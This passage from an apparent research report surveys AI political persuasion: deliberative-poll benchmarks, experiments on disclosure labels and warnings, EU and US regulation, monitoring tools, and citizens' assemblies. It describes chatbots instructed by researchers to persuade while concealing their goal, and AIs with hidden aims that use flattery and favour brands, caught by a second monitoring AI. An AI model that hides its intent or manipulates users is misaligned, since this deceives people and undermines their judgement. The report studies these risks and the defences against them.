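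In the second experiment, on immigration, some people talked to the AI, some talked to a human opponent who could earn $1 for moving them, and some read the list of arguments that both persuaders had. Walter found no significant difference between the three groups. Reading the list produced the largest shift towards the middle. Talking to a human produced the smallest, which was not distinguishable from zero. This experiment also lacked a group that received no arguments. Because it left out people who started in the middle, random variation in the remaining participants' answers would have made them look a little more moderate the second time.

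A persuader who decides in advance which position people should reach is not running a deliberation, even if that position is in the centre. On Ukraine, the midpoint was to keep aid at its current level, itself a policy some people oppose. If the scale had run from no aid to sending troops, the same chatbot would have argued for a different position.

The format of the conversation also matters. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue about issues such as postal voting. Some defended their own view against an AI, while others had to argue against their own view. Defending their own view did more to narrow the gap between people's feelings towards their own side and towards opponents, by 0.21 standard deviations, and moved their opinions further towards the other side. Arguing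 against their own view worked better when the AI treated the exchange as a joint discussion instead of a debate.

Overall, though, the AI conversations improved attitudes to opponents no more than writing an essay alone did. People who defended their own view to an AI also scored lower afterwards on support for democratic norms than people who defended it in an essay. Only 58 people wrote essays of either kind, so these comparisons with AI are not very reliable.

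None of this answers the deeper objection that people who talk to a machine don't have to justify themselves to their fellow citizens. In a deliberative poll on rent control, a landlord may have to explain a rent rise to someone who would struggle to pay it. If the landlord talks to a chatbot instead, no tenant hears the explanation or has a chance to reply. For Gutmann and Thompson, this exchange of reasons between citizens is part of what makes a decision legitimate.

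But people have always done much of their thinking alone. In 2003 the political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer reported that members of an Australian citizens' jury had changed their views more while learning about the issue than during the formal discussion that followed. Walter's reading list fits this pattern. Discussion may therefore affect how people treat those who disagree more than which opinion they reach. Argyle and colleagues' results on this were mixed, since people moved towards their opponents' position on immigration but did not come to respect them any more.

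### Why should a deliberative poll set the standard?

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt defend the benchmark in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* by pointing to how the polls work. People who disagree about whether taxes should rise can still agree that balanced information, expert questioning and discussion with opponents are good ways to reach a view, without agreeing on which way opinion ought to move. The researchers' defence rests on the assumption, which they state openly, that these good influences caused most of the change in the polls.

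They also list reasons for doubt. Experts choose what goes into the briefing papers, and no choice is completely neutral. The standard comes from Western liberal thought, and all the data come from the United States. People in a different random sample might have changed their minds in a different direction. The smallest national poll had 523 people. If individual changes in that poll had a standard deviation of 3 points, the average change would be uncertain by about a quarter of a point either way, even before allowing for how members of a small group influence each other. A chatbot might also sometimes do better than a poll, such as by supplying a fact that the briefing papers missed.

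The benchmark is new, but political theorists have disputed its foundations for decades. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Lynn Sanders argued that deliberation favours people who already know how to speak calmly and sound reasonable, which in practice often means the better off. Moderators can reduce this problem but not remove it. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont argued that once a random sample has studied an issue, its members no longer think like the public they came from, and other citizens have no particular reason to defer to them. If Lafont is right, the polls can't settle which way everyone else's opinion ought to move. A Schumpeterian would see no point in the exercise, because on that view the public has no considered will for a chatbot to match.

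These objections limit what a good score means, but they don't make the benchmark useless. Hewitt and colleagues call it procedural, yet it compares the views people end up with, not how they reached them. A chatbot that lied could pass if its lies happened to shift opinion in the same direction as the poll. The researchers accept that a model could move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons. They want developers to also test whether users' beliefs become more accurate and whether models represent different viewpoints fairly. They also warn against training models to score well on the benchmark. A company that did so would be steering its users towards conclusions that a few hundred other people had reached.

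The benchmark is even less useful for judging rival interest groups. If a tenants' union and a landlords' association argue opposite sides of the same proposal, at most one of their chatbots can move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll did. That would not show that the other had argued unfairly, because a minority may have honest reasons that fail to persuade most participants.

The method also needs a recent poll on the same question. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll. They plan to test new models on simulated users and bring in real people only when something looks wrong, which would save money but would not supply the missing polls. A local vote on rent control, for example, will almost never have a recent poll, and a persuasive chatbot has the best chance of changing the result in votes like that.

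## Do disclosure, warnings and legal rules protect people's judgement?

A town about to vote on rent control can rarely organise a deliberative poll first, but a chatbot can show a warning before any conversation. In experiments published in 2026, some warnings roughly halved the effect of a persuasive AI. The label that European law now requires, which tells people only that they are dealing with an AI, made almost no difference.

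### What people need to be told

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested both kinds of notice on 1,500 British adults. Each person discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot, all chosen because AI had easily moved opinion on them in the 19-model project. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the notice on the screen differed.

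| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (points on the 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

These figures are changes from before to after the conversation, and no control group discussed something else, so the differences between the randomly assigned groups are more reliable than the figure for any one group.

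Ninety-eight per cent of the people who saw the label remembered it, but it gave them no new information. Almost everyone in the group without a label also knew they had been talking to an AI, and nearly 30 per cent of that group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

The longer notice is an intent disclosure, which tells people what position an AI has been told to argue for, and how. It also quoted the order to hide the goal, and the experiment can't show which part of the notice mattered most. The quoted order may explain much of the notice's effect, since most people would distrust a campaign that told its chatbot to conceal what it was doing. A campaign that gave no such order might lose less influence by disclosing its instructions.

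A warning can also work without revealing a particular chatbot's aim. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, such as whether the country would have fewer problems with more emphasis on traditional family ties. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

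The warnings reduced opinion change by 48 per cent (margin of error about ±11 percentage points). The absolute reduction was small, about 2 points on the 0–100 scale, because the AI moved people less in these experiments than in the British one. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way the AI would argue. This had no detectable extra effect, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a difference of about 3 points.

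The two projects' findings are consistent if people need a reason to think about motive. An AI label doesn't give them one, but the intent disclosure and the general warning both do. A general warning is also more practical because a school, newspaper or election office can give it without the campaign's cooperation.

### Do people argue back?

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people learn over their lives how persuasion works, and use that knowledge when they recognise that someone is trying to influence them. They then become more sceptical and look for weaknesses in the argument.

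The new experiments mostly support this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants who saw the intent disclosure reported arguing against the chatbot more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They were not significantly angrier, and they sent slightly more messages than people who saw no notice (3.4 compared with 3.0). This suggests that they engaged with the argument instead of refusing to listen, which is encouraging for deliberation. But the researchers asked about arguing back only after measuring opinions, so they could not prove that arguing back caused the smaller shift in opinion. Participants also had to complete two rounds of conversation, whereas a voter who read the same notice on a phone could delete the message.

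Fisher and colleagues found with their slanted chatbots that recognising bias doesn't always protect people. Warnings can also work without helping people recognise manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people were asked to plan a trip and research a work presentation with an AI that used tricks such as flattery and favouring particular brands. A second program monitored the conversation and warned some of them when it detected a trick. The warnings cut the share of recommendations influenced by these tricks that people followed from 72 to 54 per cent, but people became no better at spotting the tricks. Across the whole experiment, 80 per cent of participants never flagged one.

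The size of that reduction is uncertain because each group had only about 30 people. Still, the result suggests that a warning can make people more cautious in general without showing them what is wrong with an argument.

### Warnings also weaken accurate AI

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) gave 2,144 Americans a reason to distrust an AI that was trying to correct them. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen, or that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

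Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others also read about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Republicans learned that he had donated to Joe Biden's re-election campaign, while Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

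This longer message reduced the AI's effect by 28 per cent, and the shorter one by 23 per cent. Of the people who saw the longer message, 22 per cent completely abandoned the mistaken belief, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw no message. People who saw the longer message also wrote more and argued more. In the British experiment, resistance protected people from a campaign's chatbot, but here it made them less likely to give up a mistaken belief.

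Politicians can use this, without lying, to discredit an AI whose answers they dislike. The researchers used only true statements about Altman and chose different ones for each party. Republicans already accuse AI models of being "woke", and some Democrats criticise them for reproducing racial and gender biases. If this continues, people may come to trust only the assistant they associate with their own party, and accurate corrections will have less effect on the people who most need them.

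A fourth group read an even-handed notice that AI can be biased despite developers' efforts to prevent it, and that people should not treat it as the final word on contested issues. The notice had no clear effect, whereas Orchinik and Rand's general warning halved persuasion. The wording may explain the difference, because the notice presented AI as an imperfect technology, while Orchinik and Rand warned that someone might be using it to manipulate people. But the experiments also covered different subjects, and a few disputed facts in economics may be harder to argue with than a position on family values.

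Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's overall trust in AI after their warning. This is reassuring, but people could still discount a true claim in the conversation they had just been warned about, even if they trusted AI as much as before.

Suppose eight in ten conversations with an AI move people's beliefs 10 points towards the truth, and the other two move them 10 points away. The average gain is 6 points. A warning that halves the effect of every conversation cuts that gain to 3 points, while a warning shown only before the misleading conversations would raise it to 7. A general warning therefore does more good when most of the AI people use is misleading, and can do harm when they use a reliable assistant.

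A contested goal may have no true answer, so a smaller shift in opinion is a poor measure of how well people's judgement is protected. A tenant who dismisses a fair argument against rent control because of a warning has not judged it any better. None of these political experiments tested whether a warning helps people tell strong arguments from weak ones. Researchers could test this by having the AI use sound arguments with some people and unsound ones with others, then checking whether the warning reduces the persuasive effect of the unsound ones more.

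Warnings may also wear off. These experiments measured one warning at a time, but someone who uses a chatbot every day might soon stop reading the warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings, though changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline.

### How people react to AI campaigning

Campaigns have a reason to avoid telling people about their chatbots. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name a political issue that mattered to them, then imagine that a campaign on the other side wanted to talk to them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether participants would talk to a person or an AI.

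People rated the outreach about half a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale if the campaign wanted to persuade them. Using AI lowered the rating by about the same amount, whatever the campaign's purpose. It also made people think worse of the organisation responsible and feel more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Trying to persuade people raised their sense of a threat to their freedom by about 0.8 points, while using AI raised it by about 0.2.

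But people were just as willing to talk to the AI as to a person. Willingness was fairly low in both cases, perhaps because few people want to discuss an issue they care about with an opponent. A campaign that looked only at its response rate would miss the damage to its reputation. In Britain, the penalty for using AI was larger on several measures when the campaign only offered information, so a public body with a neutral election chatbot might lose more goodwill than a party would.

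Participants were reacting to a description, and some might have felt differently after a useful conversation, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found similar disapproval after real conversations with a chatbot. People who saw the chatbot's instructions rated the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured tougher penalties for the campaign, while people who saw only the AI label did not.

An honest campaign therefore loses both reputation and influence. Suppose the tenants' union discloses its chatbot's aim and the landlords' association does not. If both hold the same number of conversations and disclosure halves the effect of each of the union's, the union's chance of winning under Tullock's simplest formula falls from one in two to one in three. Requiring both groups to disclose would restore even odds.

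### What European law requires

The European Union has the most developed rules, but none clearly requires a campaign to reveal what its chatbot is meant to make people believe. American rules leave larger gaps.

| Rule | Does it cover campaign chatbots? | Does it cover issues as well as candidates? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Only if significant harm is likely | Yes |
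| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Yes, if voters deal with the system directly | Referendums, but not lobbying |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Probably not | Yes, including campaigns about legislation |
| US federal rules on campaign advertisements | Unclear | Mainly candidates |
| California's 2019 bot law | Yes, if they pretend online to be human | Yes, if there is a public vote |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who provides a chatbot must design it so that people know from the start that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers include organisations that have a system developed and put it into service under their own name, so a tenants' union with its own chatbot could qualify. Companies outside the EU must comply if people inside it use the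 output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The experiments suggest that this label will barely reduce persuasion, but it may still prevent some deception. Nearly everyone in the British experiment recognised the chatbot from its long, polished replies. A voter who gets a short text from "Sam at the Tenants' Union" could more easily think a person wrote it. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, knowing that chatbots exist does not mean people can recognise one, and a notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough.

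The guidelines also go slightly beyond a plain label. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for someone) must reveal whom they act for. If this covers a campaign's chatbot, voters would learn who sponsors it. But the guidelines are not binding, and naming a sponsor may not be enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented every conversation as coming from a campaign promoting the policy, and the chatbot still shifted people's views by about 13 points unless they also saw its instructions.

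Article 50's other provisions are poorly suited to typed persuasion. Companies must mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, but the voluntary code on how to do this exempts anything under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), which includes most campaign texts. Publishers must label AI-written articles on matters of public interest, unless a qualified person has checked the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. A consultancy that publishes hundreds of policy pages for chatbots to read could avoid the label by having its staff review them properly.

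Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulative techniques that are deceptive or that people do not notice, if they seriously distort behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

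This ban is hard to use against a political campaign because an authority must show significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Tenants might pay more rent after a chatbot misled their town into rejecting rent control, but an authority would have to link that loss to the chatbot, and the result of a vote usually has many causes.

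According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the Commission's guidelines on Article 5, "lawful persuasion" can appeal to both reason and emotion, but it includes explaining the AI system's objectives. A chatbot instructed to hide its goal doesn't fit this description. That alone doesn't make it illegal, because systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm generally fall outside the ban.

A third part of the Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote, and if voters are directly exposed to their output. Makers of these systems will have to manage the risks and allow for human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties, which will now apply to election systems from December 2027. The duties will not cover a chatbot that tries to build support for a parliamentary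 bill.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, covers campaigns about legislation. Advertisements must be labelled as political and name their sponsor. If the sponsor uses personal data to target people, it must also explain how it chose them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the regulation does not govern AI chatbots. But its definition of political advertising includes messages spread "by any means", so a court might apply it to a campaign's own chatbot.

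In response to the regulation, Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU. Meta followed in July 2025, extending its ban to advertisements on social issues. Both blamed the complexity of the rules, which applied in full from October 2025. A Dublin tenants' union can no longer use Meta's advertisements to find people to talk to its chatbot, while a group with a large mailing list can still reach people that way. The regulation was meant to show citizens who is trying to persuade them, but it has also made it harder for small groups to be heard.

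### What American law allows

American federal campaign law mainly covers candidates. It requires many paid advertisements to identify who funded them, but there are no national referendums, and states set the rules for their own ballot measures. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI. It said the existing ban on fraudulently posing as a candidate or party applied regardless of the technology used. The Federal Communications Commission decided in February 2024 that the law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices, so callers generally need consent to use them. That decision does not require a chatbot to disclose its purpose in a typed conversation.

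More than half the states have passed laws on AI in elections, mostly about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. These laws typically protect candidates from being shown saying or doing something they never did, so they would not usually apply to a chatbot that gives accurate but one-sided information about rent control.

Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote. The law covers ballot measures as well as candidates, but it probably misses lobbying, and it is unclear whether an ordinary text message counts as "online". An operator can also comply by having the bot say that it is a bot, and that kind of disclosure made no difference in the British experiment.

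The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits how much further governments can go. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on unsigned campaign literature in a case brought by Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a proposed school tax. But in *Citizens United* (2010), which freed companies to spend money on elections, the court upheld rules that make political advertisers identify themselves. A law requiring a well-funded campaign to name itself as a chatbot's sponsor therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. A law forcing every volunteer to publish their chatbot's full instructions would be less likely to survive.

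Courts have been even more sceptical of bans on content. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. He found that one, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive material, conflicted with federal law. He held that the other, which banned people from distributing such material close to an election, violated the First Amendment. A state that can't easily ban faked videos of candidates will also struggle to ban a truthful chatbot for being too persuasive.

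The kind of AI persuasion that worked in Velez and colleagues' experiment, open and sustained argument, is easier to regulate than passing hints.

### Could stronger disclosure rules work?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want the law to require campaigns to disclose what their chatbots are meant to do, and want auditors to check that the disclosures are true. On the evidence so far, this is the most promising new rule. It doesn't ban any arguments, and disclosure had an effect on all 60 policies they tested. A short notice might read, "The landlords' association pays for this chatbot, which will try to persuade you to vote against rent control."

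The rule would also weaken campaigns most people support. A health service that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination would have to disclose that aim, and the chatbot might lose much of its effect. Exempting worthy causes would avoid this loss, but it would let the government decide which causes are worthy.

Disclosure would not remove the advantage of reaching more people. In the earlier example, side A's wider reach moved average opinion 2 points in A's favour. If disclosure halved the effect of every conversation, the shift would be 1 point, still in A's favour.

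A public register would make false notices easier to catch. Each campaign could file its chatbot's sponsor, position and standing instructions, and journalists or rival groups could compare the filing with the chatbot's answers. Regulation 2024/900 sets a precedent by providing for a public archive of online political advertisements. Registration could be required only above a certain number of conversations, to exempt, for example, one tenant campaigning on a $500 budget. But dishonest groups and foreign governments would not register, and a sponsor might set up an organisation with a harmless name to register in its place.

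Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that auditors could test whether an AI contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences. For instance, a landlords' chatbot might tell tenants that ending rent control would lower rents but tell investors that it would raise them. Auditors could find this by posing as both, without reading anyone's private conversations.

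Another of Forethought's tests is whether people do worse on questions about a subject after discussing related topics with the AI. This could catch selective use of facts. If a chatbot cited only favourable studies of basic income, auditors could ask its users what most of the research shows. The auditors would have to choose the questions before seeing the conversation, or they might test only what the chatbot had explained well.

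Forethought also proposes a ban on paying others to make their AI favour you. This would stop a landlords' association from paying a company to make its popular assistant favour landlords, though not from publishing material for the assistant to find. Forethought is more cautious about laws against AI falsehoods. Such laws might help if they covered only blatant falsehoods and regulators judged cases fairly, but a government could also use them to silence its opponents.

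Limits on the speed or length of a chatbot's messages would target the source of its advantage more directly. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI and shortened its replies, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. A limit would help a group that relies on human canvassers, but would make little difference between two groups with the same AI. It would also restrict careful answers as much as misleading ones, and short replies leave less room for caveats. In the United States, a limit would probably face a constitutional challenge, because in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court rejected caps on campaign spending partly because they reduce the quantity of political speech. Letting each person choose short replies would avoid most of these problems, though few might do so.

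### Can a second AI protect people?

People might not have to rely on campaigns if their own AI could watch the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a tool that labels messages that use tactics such as flattery or false urgency, highlights the wording, and explains what hidden aim the tactic might serve. In a test with 488 people seeking advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal, those who had the tool moved 78 per cent less towards that goal than those who did not.

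This is a larger reduction than any of the written warnings achieved, but the experiments are too different to rank. Smith and colleagues used everyday advice instead of policy, and they instructed their AI to be manipulative, so the tool had plenty to detect. If a chatbot politely listed 37 claims in favour of a new tax, a tool that looks for flattery would flag nothing and might falsely reassure the user.

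The design of such a tool also matters, and its help seems most useful when it is brief and arrives at the moment someone needs it. In early interviews with 12 people, Smith and colleagues found that users read short tags beneath a message but rarely opened a detailed side panel, which some found overwhelming. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no clear benefit from making people write a response to each warning instead of simply showing it. Briefing people about manipulative tactics before the conversation did not significantly help either.

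For a contested policy, an assistant would have to do more than detect the tricks of a campaign's chatbot. It could check the chatbot's main claims, point out studies it left out, and give the best argument on the other side. Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19 suggest that this could help people judge factual claims. Nobody appears to have tested such an assistant against a campaign's chatbot on a question of values.

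Whoever supplies the assistant would also gain influence over which claims people believe. If most voters used the same one, a slight slant could matter more than anything a single campaign did. Mistakes would matter too, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a faulty monitor steered people away from accurate information. They built their own tool on a model that anyone can download, partly so that independent groups could run it and users might eventually keep their conversations on their own devices. A tenant could then choose a checker from an organisation they trust, though one from the tenants' union would probably judge landlords' claims most harshly.

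## Can organised public deliberation correct for unequal persuasion?

An AI that checks a campaign's claims helps only the people who use it. Even if a town can't make its tenants' union and landlords' association equally persuasive everywhere, it could let them address one audience on equal terms. It would draw a random sample of residents, let both groups make their case, and put the residents' conclusions before the council or the voters. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments and other organisations have run more than 1,000 processes of this kind. The paper comes from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes them.

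A citizens' assembly meets over several sessions and votes on recommendations, while a deliberative poll only records participants' individual opinions. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, about 20 voters study one ballot measure and write a page about it for other voters.

### How the protections work

Random selection makes astroturfing much harder because the organisers choose whom to invite, so an interest group can't fill the room with its own supporters or with invented people. But a random sample also reflects any persuasion that has already happened. If a campaign's chatbots have won over one resident in ten, about one member in ten will arrive convinced. The method also relies on honest recruiters. In 2018 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts.

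Balanced briefing papers counter the selective use of facts and unequal reach. If an advocate cited only the three favourable studies out of ten on basic income, participants could find the other seven in their briefing papers, provided someone on the advisory committee knew about them.

Competing experts make it harder to win an argument by sheer number of claims. At America in One Room, a deliberative poll in Dallas in September 2019, participants could also send questions to neutral fact-checkers. Oregon's first panels, in 2010, were even stricter. A claim became a "key finding" only if at least 14 of a panel's 24 members considered it both relevant and accurate, and few of a chatbot's dozens of claims would meet that standard.

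Moderators, who hide their own views, limit the influence of confident talkers. The Dallas groups also never took a show of hands, and participants gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires. Both practices make participants less likely to follow an apparent majority, including one that a campaign has faked.

Having time to check a claim or hear a reply before deciding protects people from last-minute persuasion. Ireland's assembly spent five weekends on abortion over about six months. But the weeks between sessions also give lobbyists time to approach the members, which they would barely have during a single weekend.

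### What changed in Dallas

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares the 526 voters who went to Dallas with 844 who answered the same questions but did not deliberate. Of the 47 policy proposals discussed, it focuses on the 26 that most divided the parties. On 20 of these, the average Democrat and the average Republican moved closer together, while opinion in the comparison group hardly changed.

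| Proposal | Gap between the parties before (0–10 scale) | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 4.6 | 5.0 |

Both Republicans and Democrats became more opposed to admitting fewer refugees, but the gap between them narrowed because Republicans moved further. Republican support for the idea fell from 65 to 34 per cent. On the most ambitious proposals to redistribute income, the large shifts were among Democrats.

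More than 90 per cent of participants in each party, and of independents, strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This is evidence that moderators didn't steer them, although people don't always notice subtle influence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, combined the 26 answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 ten months later. Across all five subjects, no clear difference from the comparison group remained. The effects of deliberation seem to fade as those of AI persuasion do, so a government that wants to use the results should measure participants' opinions at the end of the event and act on them fairly soon.

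Participants differed more from the comparison group in their voting plans. A year after Dallas, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants and by 4 points in the comparison group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more politically engaged, since participants followed the campaign more closely and kept learning about politics. But participants were somewhat more liberal and better educated to begin with, which must explain part of the gap. A statistical model that allowed for people's starting views still underestimated Biden's support, mainly among moderate and slightly left-of-centre participants. A Republican could reasonably want to see the experiment repeated before trusting such a weekend to be neutral.

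### Ireland's assemblies and referendums

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly shows how a small group's conclusions can lead to a binding decision. In the assembly, 64 per cent voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, according to The Mary Sue's *Ireland’s Citizens’ Assembly Shows That More Information Makes People More Pro-Choice*. The assembly's recommendations on abortion went to a committee of both houses of parliament, as the Council of Europe explains. In December 2017 the committee recommended a referendum on removing the constitution's near-total ban, and in May 2018 voters removed it by 66.4 per cent to 33.6.

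Ireland had already legalised same-sex marriage in 2015, with 62 per cent voting in favour, according to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026). Involve's *The Citizens’ Assembly Behind The Irish Abortion Referendum* (2018) traces that vote to an earlier body, the Constitutional Convention, where politicians made up a third of the members.

It is hard to say how much the assemblies influenced the results. The political scientist Jane Suiter argues that the information and debate they generated affected whether and how people voted. That is plausible because Ireland's official Referendum Commission could explain a proposal but not give arguments for or against it. But de Londras (2018), in *Reforming abortion law*, also points to decades of campaigning, several deaths and adverse rulings by international human rights bodies. Since the assembly and the electorate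 voted so similarly, the assembly may mainly have shown politicians that the country was ready for change.

Other Irish votes show that the public doesn't always follow these bodies' recommendations. On the day voters approved same-sex marriage, 73 per cent rejected a lower minimum age for presidents, which the Convention had also recommended. In March 2024, after an assembly on gender equality, voters rejected new constitutional wording on the family by 68 per cent to 32 and on care by 74 per cent to 26. The government had weakened the assembly's proposal on care, so the care vote was not a clear judgement on what the assembly had recommended.

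### Oregon's one-page statement

Oregon has tried to bring the benefits of deliberation to people who do not take part. Supporters and opponents of a ballot measure argue their case to a panel of voters for four or five days. The panel then writes a statement of its key findings and the main arguments on each side, and the state prints the statement in the official pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

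The clearest test came in 2010 with Measure 73, which proposed longer minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and jail for repeat drunk drivers. The panel opposed it by 21 votes to 3. *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* (Gastil and Knobloch, 2021) describes an experiment in which 431 voters who had not yet read the pamphlet were randomly shown the panel's statement, different official material or nothing. Among those who had decided how to vote, 40.5 per cent of the statement's readers supported the measure, compared with about two thirds of everyone else. The statement also left more voters undecided, since only 45 per cent of its readers had made up their minds, against 56 per cent in the control groups.

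The measure still passed with 57 per cent of the vote, because most people never read the statement. Gastil and Knobloch offer a rough reconstruction of what happened:

| Contact with the statement | Share of voters | Support for Measure 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of it | 60 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Partly considered it | 20 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Read it thoroughly | 20 per cent | 35 per cent |

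If everyone had voted like the people who were unaware of the statement, support would have been 66 per cent. On these figures, the one-page statement lowered support by about 9 points. Campaign chatbots have changed overall support far less, mainly because they reach so few people. *Empowering Voters through Better Information* (Gastil, Knobloch and Richards, 2015) reports that 36 per cent of Oregon voters were reading the statements by 2014.

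The statements also informed readers. *The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil, 2013) reports a 2012 experiment on a corporate tax measure in which people who read the statement answered twice as many factual questions correctly as people who read nothing. They also learned more than people who read the state's explanation or the arguments that campaigns had paid to print. All five reviews in 2014, including three pilots outside Oregon's statewide system, also increased readers' knowledge.

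The panels' verdicts are less reliable than their research. Of the seven panels that voted between 2010 and 2014, four agreed with the electorate. In 2014 an Oregon panel opposed labels on genetically modified food by 11 votes to 9, while a Colorado panel supported them by the same margin. The two measures were not identical, but chance alone could produce such a difference, because a panel of 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points on an evenly split question.

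Voters seem to use the panel's arguments more than its vote. In 2010 many readers of the statement didn't know how the panel had voted, and most of those who tried to recall its vote got it wrong. This partly answers Lafont's objection that citizens have no reason to defer to a random sample, because voters can read the panel's reasons and judge for themselves. In *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making*, Gastil (2017) adds that the statement helped people connect their vote to their values, but he doubts that anyone could certify one vote as better than another.

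### Using AI inside deliberation

These processes are slow and expensive, and many organisers hope AI can help. The best-known early test is Tessler and colleagues' *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The team, at Google DeepMind, built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher, and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system simulates an election to choose one. Members then criticise the winning draft, and the system uses their criticisms to write new drafts.

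People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. They also rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views tended to converge, and the revised statements gave weight to dissenting opinions as well as the majority's. A virtual citizens' assembly that reflected the British population produced similar results.

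The system's language model dates from 2022, so a current one could probably write better statements. Other limits have more to do with the design. Members never talked to each other, and the system did not check facts, so a well-written statement could still repeat a mistake that members shared. The system also looked for wording that everyone could endorse. Tenants and landlords might all accept that housing should be "affordable and fair to owners" without getting any closer to a decision on rent control.

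Summerfield and colleagues describe a method that suits contested goals better. It produces several statements that together represent the range of opinion in a group, chosen using a mathematical definition of fair representation. They also report an experiment in which an AI suggested politer wording to Americans arguing about gun control. Participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions. The conversations improved, and participants' respect for their opponents' right to disagree increased.

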